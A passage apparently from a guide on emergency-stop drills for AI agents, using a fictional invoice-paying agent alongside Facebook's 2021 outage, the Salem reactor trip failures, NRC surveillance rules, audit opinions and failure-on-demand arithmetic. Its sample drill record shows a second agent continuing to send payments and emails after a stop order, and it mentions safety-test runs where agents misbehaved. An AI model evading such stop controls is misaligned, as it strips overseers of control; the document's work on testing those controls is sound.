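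### Resuming in stages

The rebuilt agent starts with ten invoices, and a person approves each payment. If the bank's records match the ledger afterwards, the agent moves on to small payments to established suppliers, and later to its full workload. Each stage needs a condition for moving forward and one for going back. Payments to new bank accounts come last, because they caused the incident.

Restarting a system straight to full load can cause a second failure, a risk Facebook's engineers had to consider during the outage of 4 October 2021. Janardhan (2021), then the company's head of infrastructure, explains in *More details about the October 4 outage* that a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company's name servers, which tell other computers where to find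 Facebook, then withdrew from the internet. This also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate and repair the fault. They had to go to the data centres in person, where strict physical security slowed them down. The services were unavailable for about six hours.

By the time the network returned, electricity use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. A sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused further crashes. Engineers brought the services back gradually, and Janardhan credits this to Facebook's "storm" drills, which deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. None of these drills had simulated the loss of the entire backbone, the network connecting the data centres.

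Janardhan was judging his own company's preparations, but his account is plausible because the drills had covered exactly the part of the recovery that went well. Engineers had practiced restoring load, but not reaching the machines without their usual tools. A recovery drill should therefore withhold anything the team might lose in a real stop. If revoking the invoice agent's login would lock the finance team out of its chat channel, the team has to run the drill without that channel.

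### Doing the work by hand

People still need to be paid during the recovery. A manual drill starts with the agents off, and finance staff pay fictional invoices by following the written instructions. This soon shows whether anyone still knows how to pay an invoice, has permission to use the bank's website and can find the supplier's details without the agent.

Staff probably can't do everything the agent did. CISA advises operators of water, energy, transport and other essential services to work out what they must keep running. In May 2026 it launched an initiative called CI Fortify. The aim is to preserve a "minimum viable set of operations" during a cyberattack, CISA's Matthew Rogers explained at an agency event that September, according to MeriTalk. Operators should plan for unreliable telephone, internet and supplier connections, and for attackers having some access to their operational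 technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

CI Fortify has two objectives, isolation and recovery. For isolation, operators identify their critical customers, decide how much service each one needs and prepare to run safely for weeks or months while disconnected from other networks. For recovery, they document their systems, back up important files and practise replacing components or switching to manual work in case isolation fails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Duncan Greatwood of the security vendor Xage told the magazine that isolation alone isn't enough because attackers have often been inside for some time before anyone responds. CISA also asks equipment suppliers to look for obstacles to isolation and recovery, which TechInformed says include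 contracts and licensing. For example, a program that has to confirm its licence over the internet might not run in a disconnected plant.

Rogers doubts that "short, isolated little tests" can show whether a whole system will cope, but he also tells operators to start small, for instance by checking whether staff can communicate by backup methods. The advice is consistent if the small tests lead to larger ones. Processing payments manually for an hour can reveal a missing password, but not problems that only appear after several days.

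The invoice company can estimate the third day from its backlog:

sustainable time = tolerable backlog ÷ (work arriving per day − work done by hand per day).

If 240 invoices arrive each day and the staff can pay 100, the backlog grows by 140 a day. If suppliers begin to withhold deliveries when the backlog reaches 420, the company can continue this way for three days. Paying wages and essential suppliers first reduces the harm from the backlog but not its size.

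The backlog also remains after the restart. If 240 new invoices arrive each day and the agent can process 300, it clears only 60 a day from the backlog, so it needs another week to clear 420. During the staged restart it may process only 150 a day, fewer than arrive. The plan therefore has to keep staff paying invoices by hand until the agent is back at full speed, or the backlog will grow again.

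A company can lose its AI system without ordering a stop. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to its Mythos and Fable models, which gave them an unplanned test of their fallbacks. Executives at security vendors, interviewed in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, recommend listing which business processes depend on which models, writing a fallback plan for the most important processes and finding alternative models. They expect more trouble for smaller companies, which are more likely to rely on a single model.

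An alternative model is a good fallback when the provider withdraws the original. It is less suitable after an emergency stop, because the cause may lie outside the model. If someone has put a fraudulent account in the supplier file, a new model could pay it too. Even after an ordinary withdrawal, a replacement may follow the same instructions differently, so the company should test it on fictional invoices before relying on it.

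### What to measure in recovery

Five measures describe how well an organisation copes after the halt.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to manual operation | From the stop order to the first essential task that staff complete correctly without the system | Staff had the forms and passwords ready because they expected the drill |
| Sustainable time | How long staff can keep essential work above the agreed minimum | Observers extrapolated from a few hours with a full team |
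| Time to restore | From the stop order until the system carries its normal load with all controls working | The team stopped the clock when the program started |
| Data or work lost | Records and tasks that nobody can recover, and the period they cover | The team counted only the losses it noticed |
| Errors found after restart | Wrong, missing or duplicate items that come to light within a set period | The period ended before the monthly accounts |

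Continuity planners usually set targets for how long a restore can take and how much recent data they can accept losing. Copying the data alone took GitLab around 18 hours, and it lost six hours and 40 minutes of changes, from 17:20 to midnight. Scheduled snapshots were only daily, so without a lucky extra snapshot GitLab could have lost nearly a full day of changes.

Because the planner knows how many faults were planted, the planner can count the ones the team missed. If the planner hid eight and the team found six before the restart, two got through, even if the restarted agent seems to run perfectly. A team under pressure to restore quickly will tend to skip reconciliation, and a four-hour recovery with two duplicate payments may be worse than a six-hour recovery with none. The company should therefore report the time to restore together with the errors found afterwards.

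### How ready industrial operators are

Industrial operators have been preparing for manual work much longer than companies with AI agents, but many don't know whether they could do it. SANS's ninth annual survey of industrial security (2026) questioned 696 practitioners and a smaller group of security leaders. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* reports that every leader who answered expected their plant to keep running if attackers compromised all its office IT. Of these leaders, 38% expected to run indefinitely on industrial systems cut off from the rest of the network, and 62% expected to manage temporarily with manual controls.

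Only 15% of the practitioners said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

The two groups answered different questions, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. A leader who expects to manage "temporarily" may be thinking of one day, and a plant disconnected from the office network can still have working central controls. SANS also cautions that the leaders' sample is small. The 40% who don't know are more worrying, because they could have found out from a manual drill.

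Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year. Leaders reported that their industrial tabletop exercises require the IT security team in 83% of cases, but require plant managers and frontline engineers and operators, who would have to run the plant by hand, in only 58%. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that SANS recommends including these plant staff in yearly tests. More people also need to practise because 68% of organisations said losing one or two key employees would delay or seriously endanger their response.

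Organisations that test yearly and fully include industrial systems in their continuity plans expect to recover faster. Of these, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. The previous year's survey found a similar pattern. Christopher (2025) reported in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* that organisations with frontline technicians in their exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to claim strong readiness.

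Neither result proves that testing speeds up recovery. Respondents rated themselves, and a company with enough money and staff to test every year may recover faster for other reasons. Easy tests might even make people overconfident. A stronger study would compare each plant's estimated recovery time with its actual recovery time in a drill or a real outage. A plant can make this comparison itself by asking its operators to write down their estimate before the next manual drill.

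## Recording results: passed, failed, blocked and inconclusive tests

After the invoice company's stop drill, the observers have pages of notes. Three months later, a manager wants to raise the agent's payment limit and asks whether the stop works. The notes mean little to anyone who wasn't at the drill. The engineer remembers that the agent stopped at once but has forgotten the payments that went out ten minutes after the stop order. The manager needs a record, written on the day of the drill, of what the company tested, what happened and what remained unknown.

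### The test record

Before the drill, the planner writes the first part of the record, which states the planned test and the conditions for passing it. Someone other than the planner signs and dates this part. Without written conditions, people tend to adjust the standard to fit the result. For example, if the agent takes 50 seconds to stop, they may decide that a minute is a reasonable limit.

The record also lists the versions of the agent, the model and the stop command, and any setting that differs from production, because a result can mislead people who don't know the settings. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that the 10 bad runs out of 122 in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests are not a failure rate for commercial AI, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

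The timeline should come from the receiving systems' logs, and any explanation of it should go in a separate entry. Eurasia Review recommends keeping what an agent did separate from researchers' hypotheses about what it intended. The engineer's explanations should also be kept separate from observations. If the second agent kept running, for example, "the command reaches only one server" is a guess about the cause and could lead to the wrong repair.

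Each pass condition then receives one of four verdicts. A test passes if the result meets the condition and fails if it doesn't. Software testers use the same two verdicts, and the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's definition, reproduced in imbus' *Glossary of software testing terms*, is that a test has passed when the actual result matches the expected one. A test is blocked if the team could not start or finish it because something it needed was missing, refused or broken. If a control blocks a bad payment during a drill, that does not make the test itself blocked. A test is inconclusive if it finished but left too little evidence for a pass or a fail.

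The record below is for the drill in which the company gave the stop command alone, without asking the bank to hold the batch.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned test | Give the stop command at 10:20 while both agents are working. Watch until 11:05. |
| Pass conditions, signed four days earlier | 1. The first agent's process ends within 60 seconds. 2. The second agent's process ends within 60 seconds. 3. No payment or email leaves after the order. 4. Every service refuses the agents' credentials once the engineer has revoked them. 5. Neither agent returns when the server restarts. |
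| System version | Invoice agent 3.2, stop command 1.4, the model version that the supplier reported that morning. Imitation bank set to half-hourly batches. |
| People | K. Doyle gave the order. S. Malik watched the screen and P. Novak the receiving systems. H. Grant could abort. |
| Timeline from independent logs | 10:20:00 stop order. 10:20:03 first agent's process ends. 10:30:00 five payments leave. 10:37:12 second agent emails a supplier. 10:50:00 scheduled email leaves. 11:05:00 watch ends, second agent still running. 11:06:10 services refuse the credentials. |
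| Deviations | The credentials had expired at 11:00, before Malik tried them. Nobody present had permission to restart the server. |
| Verdicts | 1 passed. 2 failed. 3 failed, with seven residual actions. 4 inconclusive. 5 blocked. |
| Evidence | Bank and mail logs, screen recording, process lists from 09:58 and 11:05, all copied to the audit folder. |
| Findings | Four, one for each condition that did not pass. For example, the stop command does not end the second agent. Owner: Doyle. Severity: high. Deadline: two weeks. Closes when the second agent ends within 60 seconds in a repeat drill. |

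The test of the fourth condition gave no evidence about revocation, because the credentials had already expired when the services refused them. Malik could easily have marked the condition as passed, since every service refused the credentials. The company has to repeat this check earlier in the drill, before the credentials expire.

Some of the most important evidence shows that something didn't happen. Tsipursky asks which broadband operator can show an independent record of a stopped task, including the delayed work that never ran. As in the isolation check, someone has to confirm that an empty log was still recording. Novak can do this by sending a labelled request to the imitation bank shortly before the watch ends. If the log shows that request but no payments, it is convincing evidence that no payments were sent.

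The record has five separate verdicts and no overall one. If a manager insists on a single word, it should be "failed", but the separate verdicts show what to repair, what to repeat and what still needs a first test.

### Salem's hidden failure

Two failures at a nuclear power plant in New Jersey show how a single verdict can hide a broken control. In February 1983 the automatic emergency stop failed at Salem Unit 1, and the plant's staff didn't know for four days.

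A reactor trip, the emergency stop of a nuclear reactor, releases control rods that drop into the core and shut down the reaction. At Salem, the electricity that held the rods up ran through two circuit breakers, and opening either one would release the rods. The automatic protection system opened a breaker by cutting power to its undervoltage trip attachment, which released a latch. When an operator tripped the reactor by hand, the switch also sent power to a second device, the shunt trip, which could open the breaker without the attachment.

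On 22 February the reactor was starting up at 20% power when the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a trip signal. Neither breaker opened. *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. An electrical fault had set off a large number of alarms, and the operators had spent 20 to 30 seconds assessing the plant before deciding to stop the reactor. Their decision came at almost the same moment as the automatic signal by coincidence, and was not a response to the breaker failure.

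The investigators concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor, and they missed the failure of the breakers. The plant restarted, and on 25 February, at 12% power, the protection system signalled another trip and again neither breaker opened. The operators stopped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the company discovered the first failure on 26 February, when it re-examined a computer printout from four days earlier in response to the NRC's questions. The NRC later estimated a roughly 0.5% probability that the two events together would have led to core damage.

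An entry of "reactor trip: successful" on 22 February would have been true, since the rods had dropped and the reactor was off, but it would have omitted the failure of the automatic trip. Recording each path on its own line, as "manual trip: passed" and "automatic trip: failed", would have shown a strong reason not to restart.

Salem's routine tests had a similar weakness. The company operated the breakers every week with the shunt trip but tested each breaker's undervoltage attachment only once every two months. A log that recorded only whether the breaker opened would have consisted mostly of passes for the shunt trip, which the automatic signal didn't use. The NRC concluded that the testing was ineffective at detecting this kind of failure. It also listed frequent operation among the possible causes of the wear that made the latches stick, so the weekly tests may have contributed to the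 problem.

The company had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip. It then adopted one that required the shift supervisor to record the plant's condition beforehand, any protective equipment out of service, whether the trip was manual or automatic, and the computer's sequence of events. The supervisor also had to list any alarms that should have activated but didn't. This is useful to record in a drill too, because observers may not notice a missing alarm. The operators were not fully familiar with the printouts, so the NRC had an instrument specialist read each one before a restart.

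An NRC task force studied what the failures meant for other reactors and published its results as NUREG-1000. NRC's *Issue 75* summarises the requirements that followed. Plants had to be able to record and recall the data needed to diagnose an unplanned shutdown. Plants with Westinghouse reactors, like Salem's, or Babcock & Wilcox reactors also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip. All plants had to test each way of tripping the reactor independently. According to the NRC, W. Kerr asked at a meeting on the report how a second trip mechanism would address a problem that the task force had attributed to poor maintenance and poor management. His question was reasonable, since neglect can disable both mechanisms. Testing each one independently would at least show which had failed.

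OpenAI's September 2026 incident followed the same pattern at a slower pace. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. In a drill, an entry that read only "run stopped" would leave out the more important result, which is that the automatic stop failed. The invoice company should therefore give separate verdicts to the automatic trigger, the engineer's command, the revocation of credentials and the bank's hold, even when one of them stops all the work before the others can act. If a control had no chance to act, its test is inconclusive, and the team has to repeat it with the faster control switched off.

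### What blocks a test

Software testers have long distinguished blocked tests from failed ones. The Software Testing Notebook (2011), a blog that reproduces a standard glossary, defines a blocked test case as one that testers cannot run because its preconditions are not met. If a program's login page is broken, for example, testers cannot try any of the functions behind it. Marking those functions as failed would send programmers looking for faults that may not exist, and omitting them would suggest that they needed no testing.

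In software testing, a blocked test usually waits until somebody fixes the precondition. A blocked emergency stop drill is more urgent because whatever prevented the drill may also prevent a real stop.

| Cause | Example at the invoice company | What it reveals about a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No isolated environment | The imitation bank isn't ready, so a drill would send real payments | The first full trial of the stop will take place on real money |
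| Nobody authorised to operate the control | The only person who may revoke the agents' credentials is on holiday | The agents may keep their access until that person returns |
| A supplier refuses | The bank won't practise holding a batch | The company doesn't know whether the bank would hold a real one, or how quickly |
| Nobody can read the logs | The mail provider keeps the delivery records and releases them on request within three days | The company could order a stop but couldn't confirm it until three days later |
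| The system is too important to stop | Finance refuses any interruption because wages depend on the agent | Managers will hesitate to order a stop, and staff may have no other way to pay wages |

The company learns more from some of these causes than from others. If nobody on duty is authorised to revoke the credentials, it learns almost as much as it would from a failure. The drill hasn't shown whether revocation works, but it has shown that the company can't give the order. The observers should therefore mark revocation as blocked and the availability of an authorised person as failed.

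A supplier's refusal is harder to interpret. The bank may refuse to hold an imaginary batch because its staff are busy, yet hold a real one within minutes if a customer reports fraud, or its contract may not require it to hold anything. The company can reduce this uncertainty without a drill by asking the bank to put in writing who may request a hold and how long it takes. The engineer will then know whom to phone, but a written answer is weaker evidence than a successful hold, so the test stays blocked.

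If the mail records are unavailable, the result depends on when the observers find out. If they find out before the drill, they don't start, because they couldn't tell whether any mail was sent after the stop order, and the test is blocked. If they find out afterwards, the test is inconclusive. The team should then try to get the records before repeating the drill, because they may still show whether any mail was sent.

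A team that calls a system "too important to stop" may be making an excuse or describing it accurately, so the planner should find out why the team refused the drill before recording the cause. Finance may have good reason to refuse a drill on the last Friday of the month but no objection the following Tuesday, in which case the planner should choose a better day. If finance also refuses on the Tuesday, the company has a system it believes it can't do without for an hour. Since the drill runs on a copy of the agents with fictional invoices, the refusal may also mean that finance doesn't trust that the copy is isolated.

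### Scoring twenty planned tests

Suppose the company plans 20 tests for the year. By December, 12 have passed, 3 have failed and 5 are blocked. A manager who asks for the pass rate could be told 80%, based on the 15 tests that were run, or 60%, based on all 20 that were planned.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Passed ÷ completed | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% |
| Passed ÷ planned | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Passed ÷ planned, if all five blocked tests would have passed | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |

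The 60% figure is also the result if all five blocked tests would have failed. If the company had managed to run everything, the pass rate would therefore have been somewhere between 60% and 85%. In general, with N planned tests, P passes and U tests that are blocked or inconclusive,

lowest possible pass rate = P ÷ N, and highest possible pass rate = (P + U) ÷ N.

The 80% figure falls inside this range, but it is a good estimate of the full result only if the blocked tests resemble the completed ones, and often they don't. Tests that involve several suppliers, unusual permissions or a critical system are more likely to be blocked, and those are also the parts of a stop most likely to go wrong. If all five blocked tests needed the bank's cooperation, for example, the company would have an 80% pass rate but no evidence about the hold that would have caught the nine payments in its original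 incident.

The company could also raise its pass rate without improving anything. If it had cancelled two of the three tests that failed, the rate would have been 12 ÷ 13, or 92%. The share of planned tests passed would still have been 60%, and the range would have widened to between 60% and 95% because the company would have had fewer results. Removing tests from the plan would raise this share too. Without the five blocked tests, 12 out of 20 becomes 12 out of 15. The company should therefore set the list of planned tests at the start of the year and give a reason for every later change.

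Better testing can lower the usual pass rate. Suppose the bank agrees to help the following year, and the company repeats all 20 tests. The 15 it completed before give the same results, and of the other five, three pass and two fail. On a chart of completed tests, the pass rate drops from 80% to 75% (15 out of 20). The team appears to be getting worse, although no control has deteriorated and the company has found two faults it can repair. A chart of the range would show it narrowing from between 60% and 85% to exactly 75%.

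The range counts all tests equally, but a failure to stop payments matters more than a failure to stop reminder emails, and a high total can hide the more serious failure. The NRC found a small example of this at Salem, where the company retrained its operators after the failures. One trainee scored 93% on the first exam and 73% on a second exam on different material. The company averaged the two and passed the trainee with 83%, above the required 80%. The NRC objected that averaging two different tests doesn't ensure that someone understands all of the material. The invoice company should list any failed or blocked test of a critical control by name, next to the totals.

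These percentages measure how much of the plan the company has carried out and with what result. They don't measure the probability that the stop will work in a real emergency, which depends on how often the company has tested each control and under what conditions.

### Nuclear and audit rules for missing evidence

At American nuclear plants, an overdue safety test generally counts as a failure. Each plant has a list of limiting conditions for operation, which state what must be working for the reactor to run, and each condition comes with tests and a schedule. Under rule SR 3.0.1, in the NRC's *Surveillance Requirement (SR) Applicability*, failure to perform a test on schedule "shall be failure to meet" the condition. The plant must then take the action prescribed for that condition, which in some cases is to shut down the reactor.

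Two provisions relax the rule. SR 3.0.2 lets a plant extend the interval between tests by 25%. SR 3.0.3 applies when staff discover they have missed a test. NRC's *SR Applicability* allows them to delay declaring the condition unmet for up to 24 hours or the test's normal interval, whichever is greater, so they can perform the test. If the delay exceeds 24 hours, they must evaluate and manage the risk. If they still haven't performed the test when the delay ends, they must declare the condition unmet immediately.

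Under this rule, the invoice company, which runs a stop drill every 30 days, could stretch the interval to 37.5 days. If a manager noticed on day 40 that nobody had run the drill, the company would have up to 30 more days, until day 70, provided it assessed the risk of waiting. After that, it would have to treat the stop as not working and do whatever it had planned for that case, such as having a person approve every payment. An older version, which the NRC reproduced, allowed 24 hours or the normal interval, whichever was less, so the company would have had only until day 41.

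The NRC introduced the grace period because plants were shutting down unnecessarily. Its letter to reactor operators, *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)* (1987), calls it "overly conservative" to assume that equipment doesn't work just because a test was missed. The vast majority of these tests show that the equipment works, so a missed test mainly means that the plant hasn't verified this. An unnecessary shutdown also has risks, since it can disrupt the plant's operation and put demands on its safety systems.

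This reasoning depends on a long history of passed tests. A company that has failed 3 of its 15 completed drills can't say that the vast majority of its controls work, and one that has never tried a particular control has no history for it. Such a company could reasonably allow itself a much shorter grace period than a nuclear plant, perhaps a few days, and none for a control that has never passed.

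The nuclear rules also cover faults that come to light without a test. NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model specifications for one type of reactor, separates performing a test from meeting its requirements. If staff already know that the equipment would not satisfy the requirements, the plant hasn't met them, even if nobody has run the test. Likewise, if the engineer has read the code of the stop command and knows that it ignores the second agent, the company should record a failure straight away and not list the drill as blocked until the test environment is ready.

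Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company can't or won't show them the evidence they need. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish edition of the international auditing standard ISA 705, requires auditors to modify their opinion when the evidence shows a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. They must also modify it when they can't obtain sufficient evidence to conclude that there is no such misstatement. In that second case, the accounts "may be" materially misstated, in the words of the XRB's New Zealand edition.

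The type of opinion also depends on how far the problem extends. An earlier edition, *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, sets out the possibilities.

| | Material but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot obtain the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

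An auditor can give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for a stated matter, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion on them. A stop test report can make the same distinction. If the bank's refusal is the only gap, the team can report that the stop worked in every other test but that they couldn't test the hold on queued payments. If the company has no isolated environment, every live drill is blocked, and the team should say that they have no basis for judging whether the stop works. Passing the tabletop exercises doesn't change this, because nobody operated a control during them.

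On the audit scale, a qualified opinion can mean either that the auditor found an error or that evidence was missing, so the reader has to check the explanation to find out which. With separate verdicts for "failed" and "blocked", someone deciding what to do about an emergency stop can see immediately whether to repair the control or remove the obstacle to testing it.

The nuclear rule is stricter than the auditor's. Once the grace period ends, the plant must treat the equipment as failed, whereas the auditor only has to tell readers about the gap. Which rule suits a stop procedure depends on what the system can do. A company can tolerate a disclosed gap in testing the stop for an agent that sorts incoming mail, but if an agent can move large sums of money, the company should eventually treat an untested stop as a broken one.

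### Status, cause and severity

Project managers may object that many blocked tests are harmless. An observer falls ill, a meeting overruns or the test server needs an update, and the team runs the drill a week later. If every such delay becomes a finding with an owner and a deadline, the list grows until nobody reads it, and a serious finding, such as the bank's refusal to hold a batch, is overlooked among routine delays. The NRC's argument for a grace period supports this view, because most overdue tests would have passed.

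The objection is right about the list but doesn't justify leaving harmless blocks out of the results. When an observer is ill, nobody is at fault, but the company still doesn't know whether the control works. Until someone runs that test, the range of possible pass rates should allow for either result. The NRC made a similar distinction when it proposed giving plants more time for missed tests. It said plants would record each missed deadline in their corrective action programme, where inspectors could review it, and run the test at the first reasonable opportunity.

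A better way to keep the list readable is to record the status, the cause and the severity of each test separately.

| Test | Status | Cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent that drafts payment reminders | Blocked | Observer ill | Low: a person sends every reminder, and the same test passed last month |
| Stop both invoice agents at the new, higher payment limit | Blocked | Observer ill | High: nobody has tested the stop at this limit, and the limit rises on Monday |
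| Bank holds a batch already in the queue | Blocked | Bank refuses to take part | High: no other control can stop payments in the queue |
| Neither agent returns after a restart | Blocked | Nobody present may restart the server | Medium: a second control would cut off their network access |

Sickness blocked both of the first two tests, but they differ greatly in severity. A company that ranked its blocked tests by cause alone would rank these two equally, and the higher payment limit would take effect before anyone had tested the stop.

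Recording the cause separately also shortens the list of work. If the missing imitation bank blocks four tests, the company records four blocked tests, each a gap in the evidence, but only one finding, with one owner and one deadline. Completing the imitation bank lets all four tests go ahead.

To judge the severity of a blocked test, the company should consider how much harm the untested control is meant to prevent, whether another control would prevent it, and whether the obstacle would also be present in an emergency. For example, an observer's illness wouldn't stop the engineer from giving a real order, but a missing permission would. The company should also consider how likely the control is to work, but it should lower the rating for this reason only if previous results support a high estimate.

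The severity then determines what the agent may do in the meantime. Tsipursky proposes that successful tests should justify carefully expanding an agent's powers, and that a failed test should lead to a repair before they expand. A blocked test doesn't justify expanding them, so the payment limit shouldn't rise on Monday. For the most severe blocks, the company may have to reduce the agent's powers, for example by requiring a person to approve each payment until the bank shows it can hold a batch.

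Severity ratings can also hide bad news, because a manager who wants a tidy report can rate every blocked test as low severity. Someone who isn't responsible for the control should therefore set the rating, and a low rating should expire. If a monthly test is blocked twice in a row, its severity rises by one level whatever the cause, because the agent has by then run for two months without anyone testing that control.

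## How often to test and how much a run of passes proves

A stop control that nobody has tried for two months may have been broken for most of that time. Many faults are obvious in normal operation. For example, if the invoice agent loses its connection to the bank, payments stop and suppliers complain. But nobody uses the stop command in normal operation, so a server update can remove the command's permission to end the second agent without anyone noticing. People discover a hidden failure like this only when they test the control or need it.

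Chemical plants have the same problem with valves and sensors that do nothing until something goes wrong. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the probability of an undetected dangerous failure keeps rising until somebody finds and repairs the fault. Plant engineers use a short formula to work out how often to test. The invoice company can use it too, as long as it knows which of the formula's assumptions don't suit software.

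### The chance that a stop fails when needed

Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures, in failures per year, and T the time between tests, in years. Assume for now that each test finds any fault and that the team repairs it immediately. When λT is small, the chance that the control breaks between two tests is about λT. The fault can arise at any point between them, so on average it arises halfway through and lasts for T/2. The control is therefore broken for this fraction of the time:

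λT × (T/2) ÷ T = λT/2.

If emergencies come at random moments, this is also the chance that the control is broken when someone needs it. Engineers call it the average probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the stop command develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, so λ = 0.1. With a full test once a year, the probability that the command would fail in an emergency is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05, or one in 20, and it would be broken for about 18 days in an average year. With a full test every month, the probability falls to about 0.004, and the command would be broken for about a day and a half per year.

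In their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand reach the same formula by averaging the chance that the control is broken at time t after a test, 1 − e^(−λt), from 0 to T. For the yearly test, the exact average is 0.048, so the shortcut slightly overestimates the chance that the control is broken.

The calculation is useful only if tests are much more frequent than emergencies. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a rule of thumb: the number of emergencies per year multiplied by T, the time between tests in years, should be well below 1. If the company has to stop its agent four times a year but tests the command once a year, the product is 4, and a real emergency will usually reveal a fault before a drill does.

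Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Testing and Maintenance* that mistakes during a test, or in putting the equipment back into service, can introduce new faults. This limits the benefit of testing more often. At the invoice company, the engineer might forget to point the stop command back at the live agents after a drill. If this happens after one drill in 100 and goes unnoticed until the next, it adds 0.01 to the probability of failure no matter how often the company tests, more than twice the 0.004 from all the other faults. A quick check of the command's target after each drill would remove most of this risk.

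### Partial tests

Few real tests find every kind of hidden fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that they do "overly optimistic for many applications", because deliberately upsetting a chemical process to test its safety system is often impractical or dangerous. The invoice company's monthly drill is also incomplete. It uses an imitation bank, so it wouldn't show if the real bank had stopped holding batches on request.

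Suppose the monthly drill can detect 70% of the hidden faults that arise, and nobody tests for the other 30% for five years. The company calculates each group with its own interval and adds the results:

0.7 × 0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.003 + 0.075 = 0.078.

With 60 monthly drills over five years, the company's stop has a 0.078 probability of failing when needed, compared with 0.05 if the company had instead run five full tests, one a year. Running the same drill every week would only reduce the probability from 0.078 to 0.076. Adding one full test a year to the monthly drills would reduce it to 0.018.

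Plants face this choice with shutdown valves, which normally stand open and have to close in an emergency. Closing one completely often means stopping production, and every restart carries some risk. A partial-stroke test moves the valve only 15% or 20% of the way. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, this is meant to show whether the valve is stuck without disturbing the process. The test can't show whether the valve would close tightly.

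HSE's worked example uses invented failure rates for a valve that the plant can fully close only once every four years. Without partial-stroke tests, the probability of failure on demand is 0.032. A partial-stroke test every three months lowers it to 0.015. Even hourly partial-stroke tests would not bring it below 0.014, because the faults they miss still go untested for four years.

A plant can use partial tests to make the valve more reliable, or to save money by closing it completely less often. Saving money this way is risky if the engineers overestimate what the partial test detects. If the invoice company believes that its monthly drill finds 95% of faults, it will calculate that running full tests five years apart gives a probability of failure of about 0.017. If the drill actually finds 70%, the probability is 0.078, almost five times as high.

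Fully closing a valve also misses some faults. In an example from Process Industry Informer, a partial stroke detects 60% of a valve's hidden faults, adding a full stroke raises this to 70%, and adding another full stroke under operating conditions raises it to 90%. The valve also can't protect the plant during a test, according to the article. A stop drill in an isolated environment avoids this problem because the live agents can still be stopped, as long as someone other than the engineer in the drill is on call for them.

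By the same arithmetic, a test that is repeatedly blocked adds much more risk than one that is run late. If an observer is ill and the team runs a monthly test one month late, the interval for the faults it covers doubles to two months. If the test covers 30% of faults, the delay adds only about 0.001 to the probability of failure during that time. If the bank refuses to take part every month for five years, those faults contribute 0.075. Each month's report shows only one missing result, even though the time since the last real test keeps growing.

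### What a run of passes proves

The value of λ has been a guess so far. The company would like to base it on evidence from its own drills, but a short run of passes proves little.

Let p be the probability that the stop fails in a drill. If the drills are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

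After ten passes in a row, the 95% upper bound on the stop's failure probability is about 26%, because a stop that fails 26% of the time would pass ten drills in a row only about 5% of the time. The ten passes are good evidence that the stop fails no more often than that. They don't rule out a stop that fails one time in five, which would have an 11% chance of passing all ten drills.

| Passes in a row, no failures | 95% upper bound | Time needed with monthly drills |
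|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 29 | 10% | Almost 2½ years |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 25 years |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If they have done more than 30 operations, the upper bound on the complication's rate is about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of operations. The shortcut works equally well for drills, and 59 passes with no failures give an upper bound of 5.1% on the failure rate.

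Only completed tests count towards n. If the company plans 12 monthly drills, five are blocked and the other seven pass, the bound is 35% instead of the 22% that 12 passes would have given.

The upper bound is not an estimate of how often the stop fails, and using it as one can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the stop command has passed 59 drills and the procedure for revoking credentials has passed ten. Their bounds, 5% and 26%, differ only because the stop command has been tested more. A manager who reads the bounds as failure rates might replace a sound procedure that only needed more drills. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations.

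The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with earlier knowledge, such as how often similar commands have failed elsewhere. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on how the statistician represents ignorance. Two standard ways give expected failure rates of 8.3% and 4.5% after ten passes.

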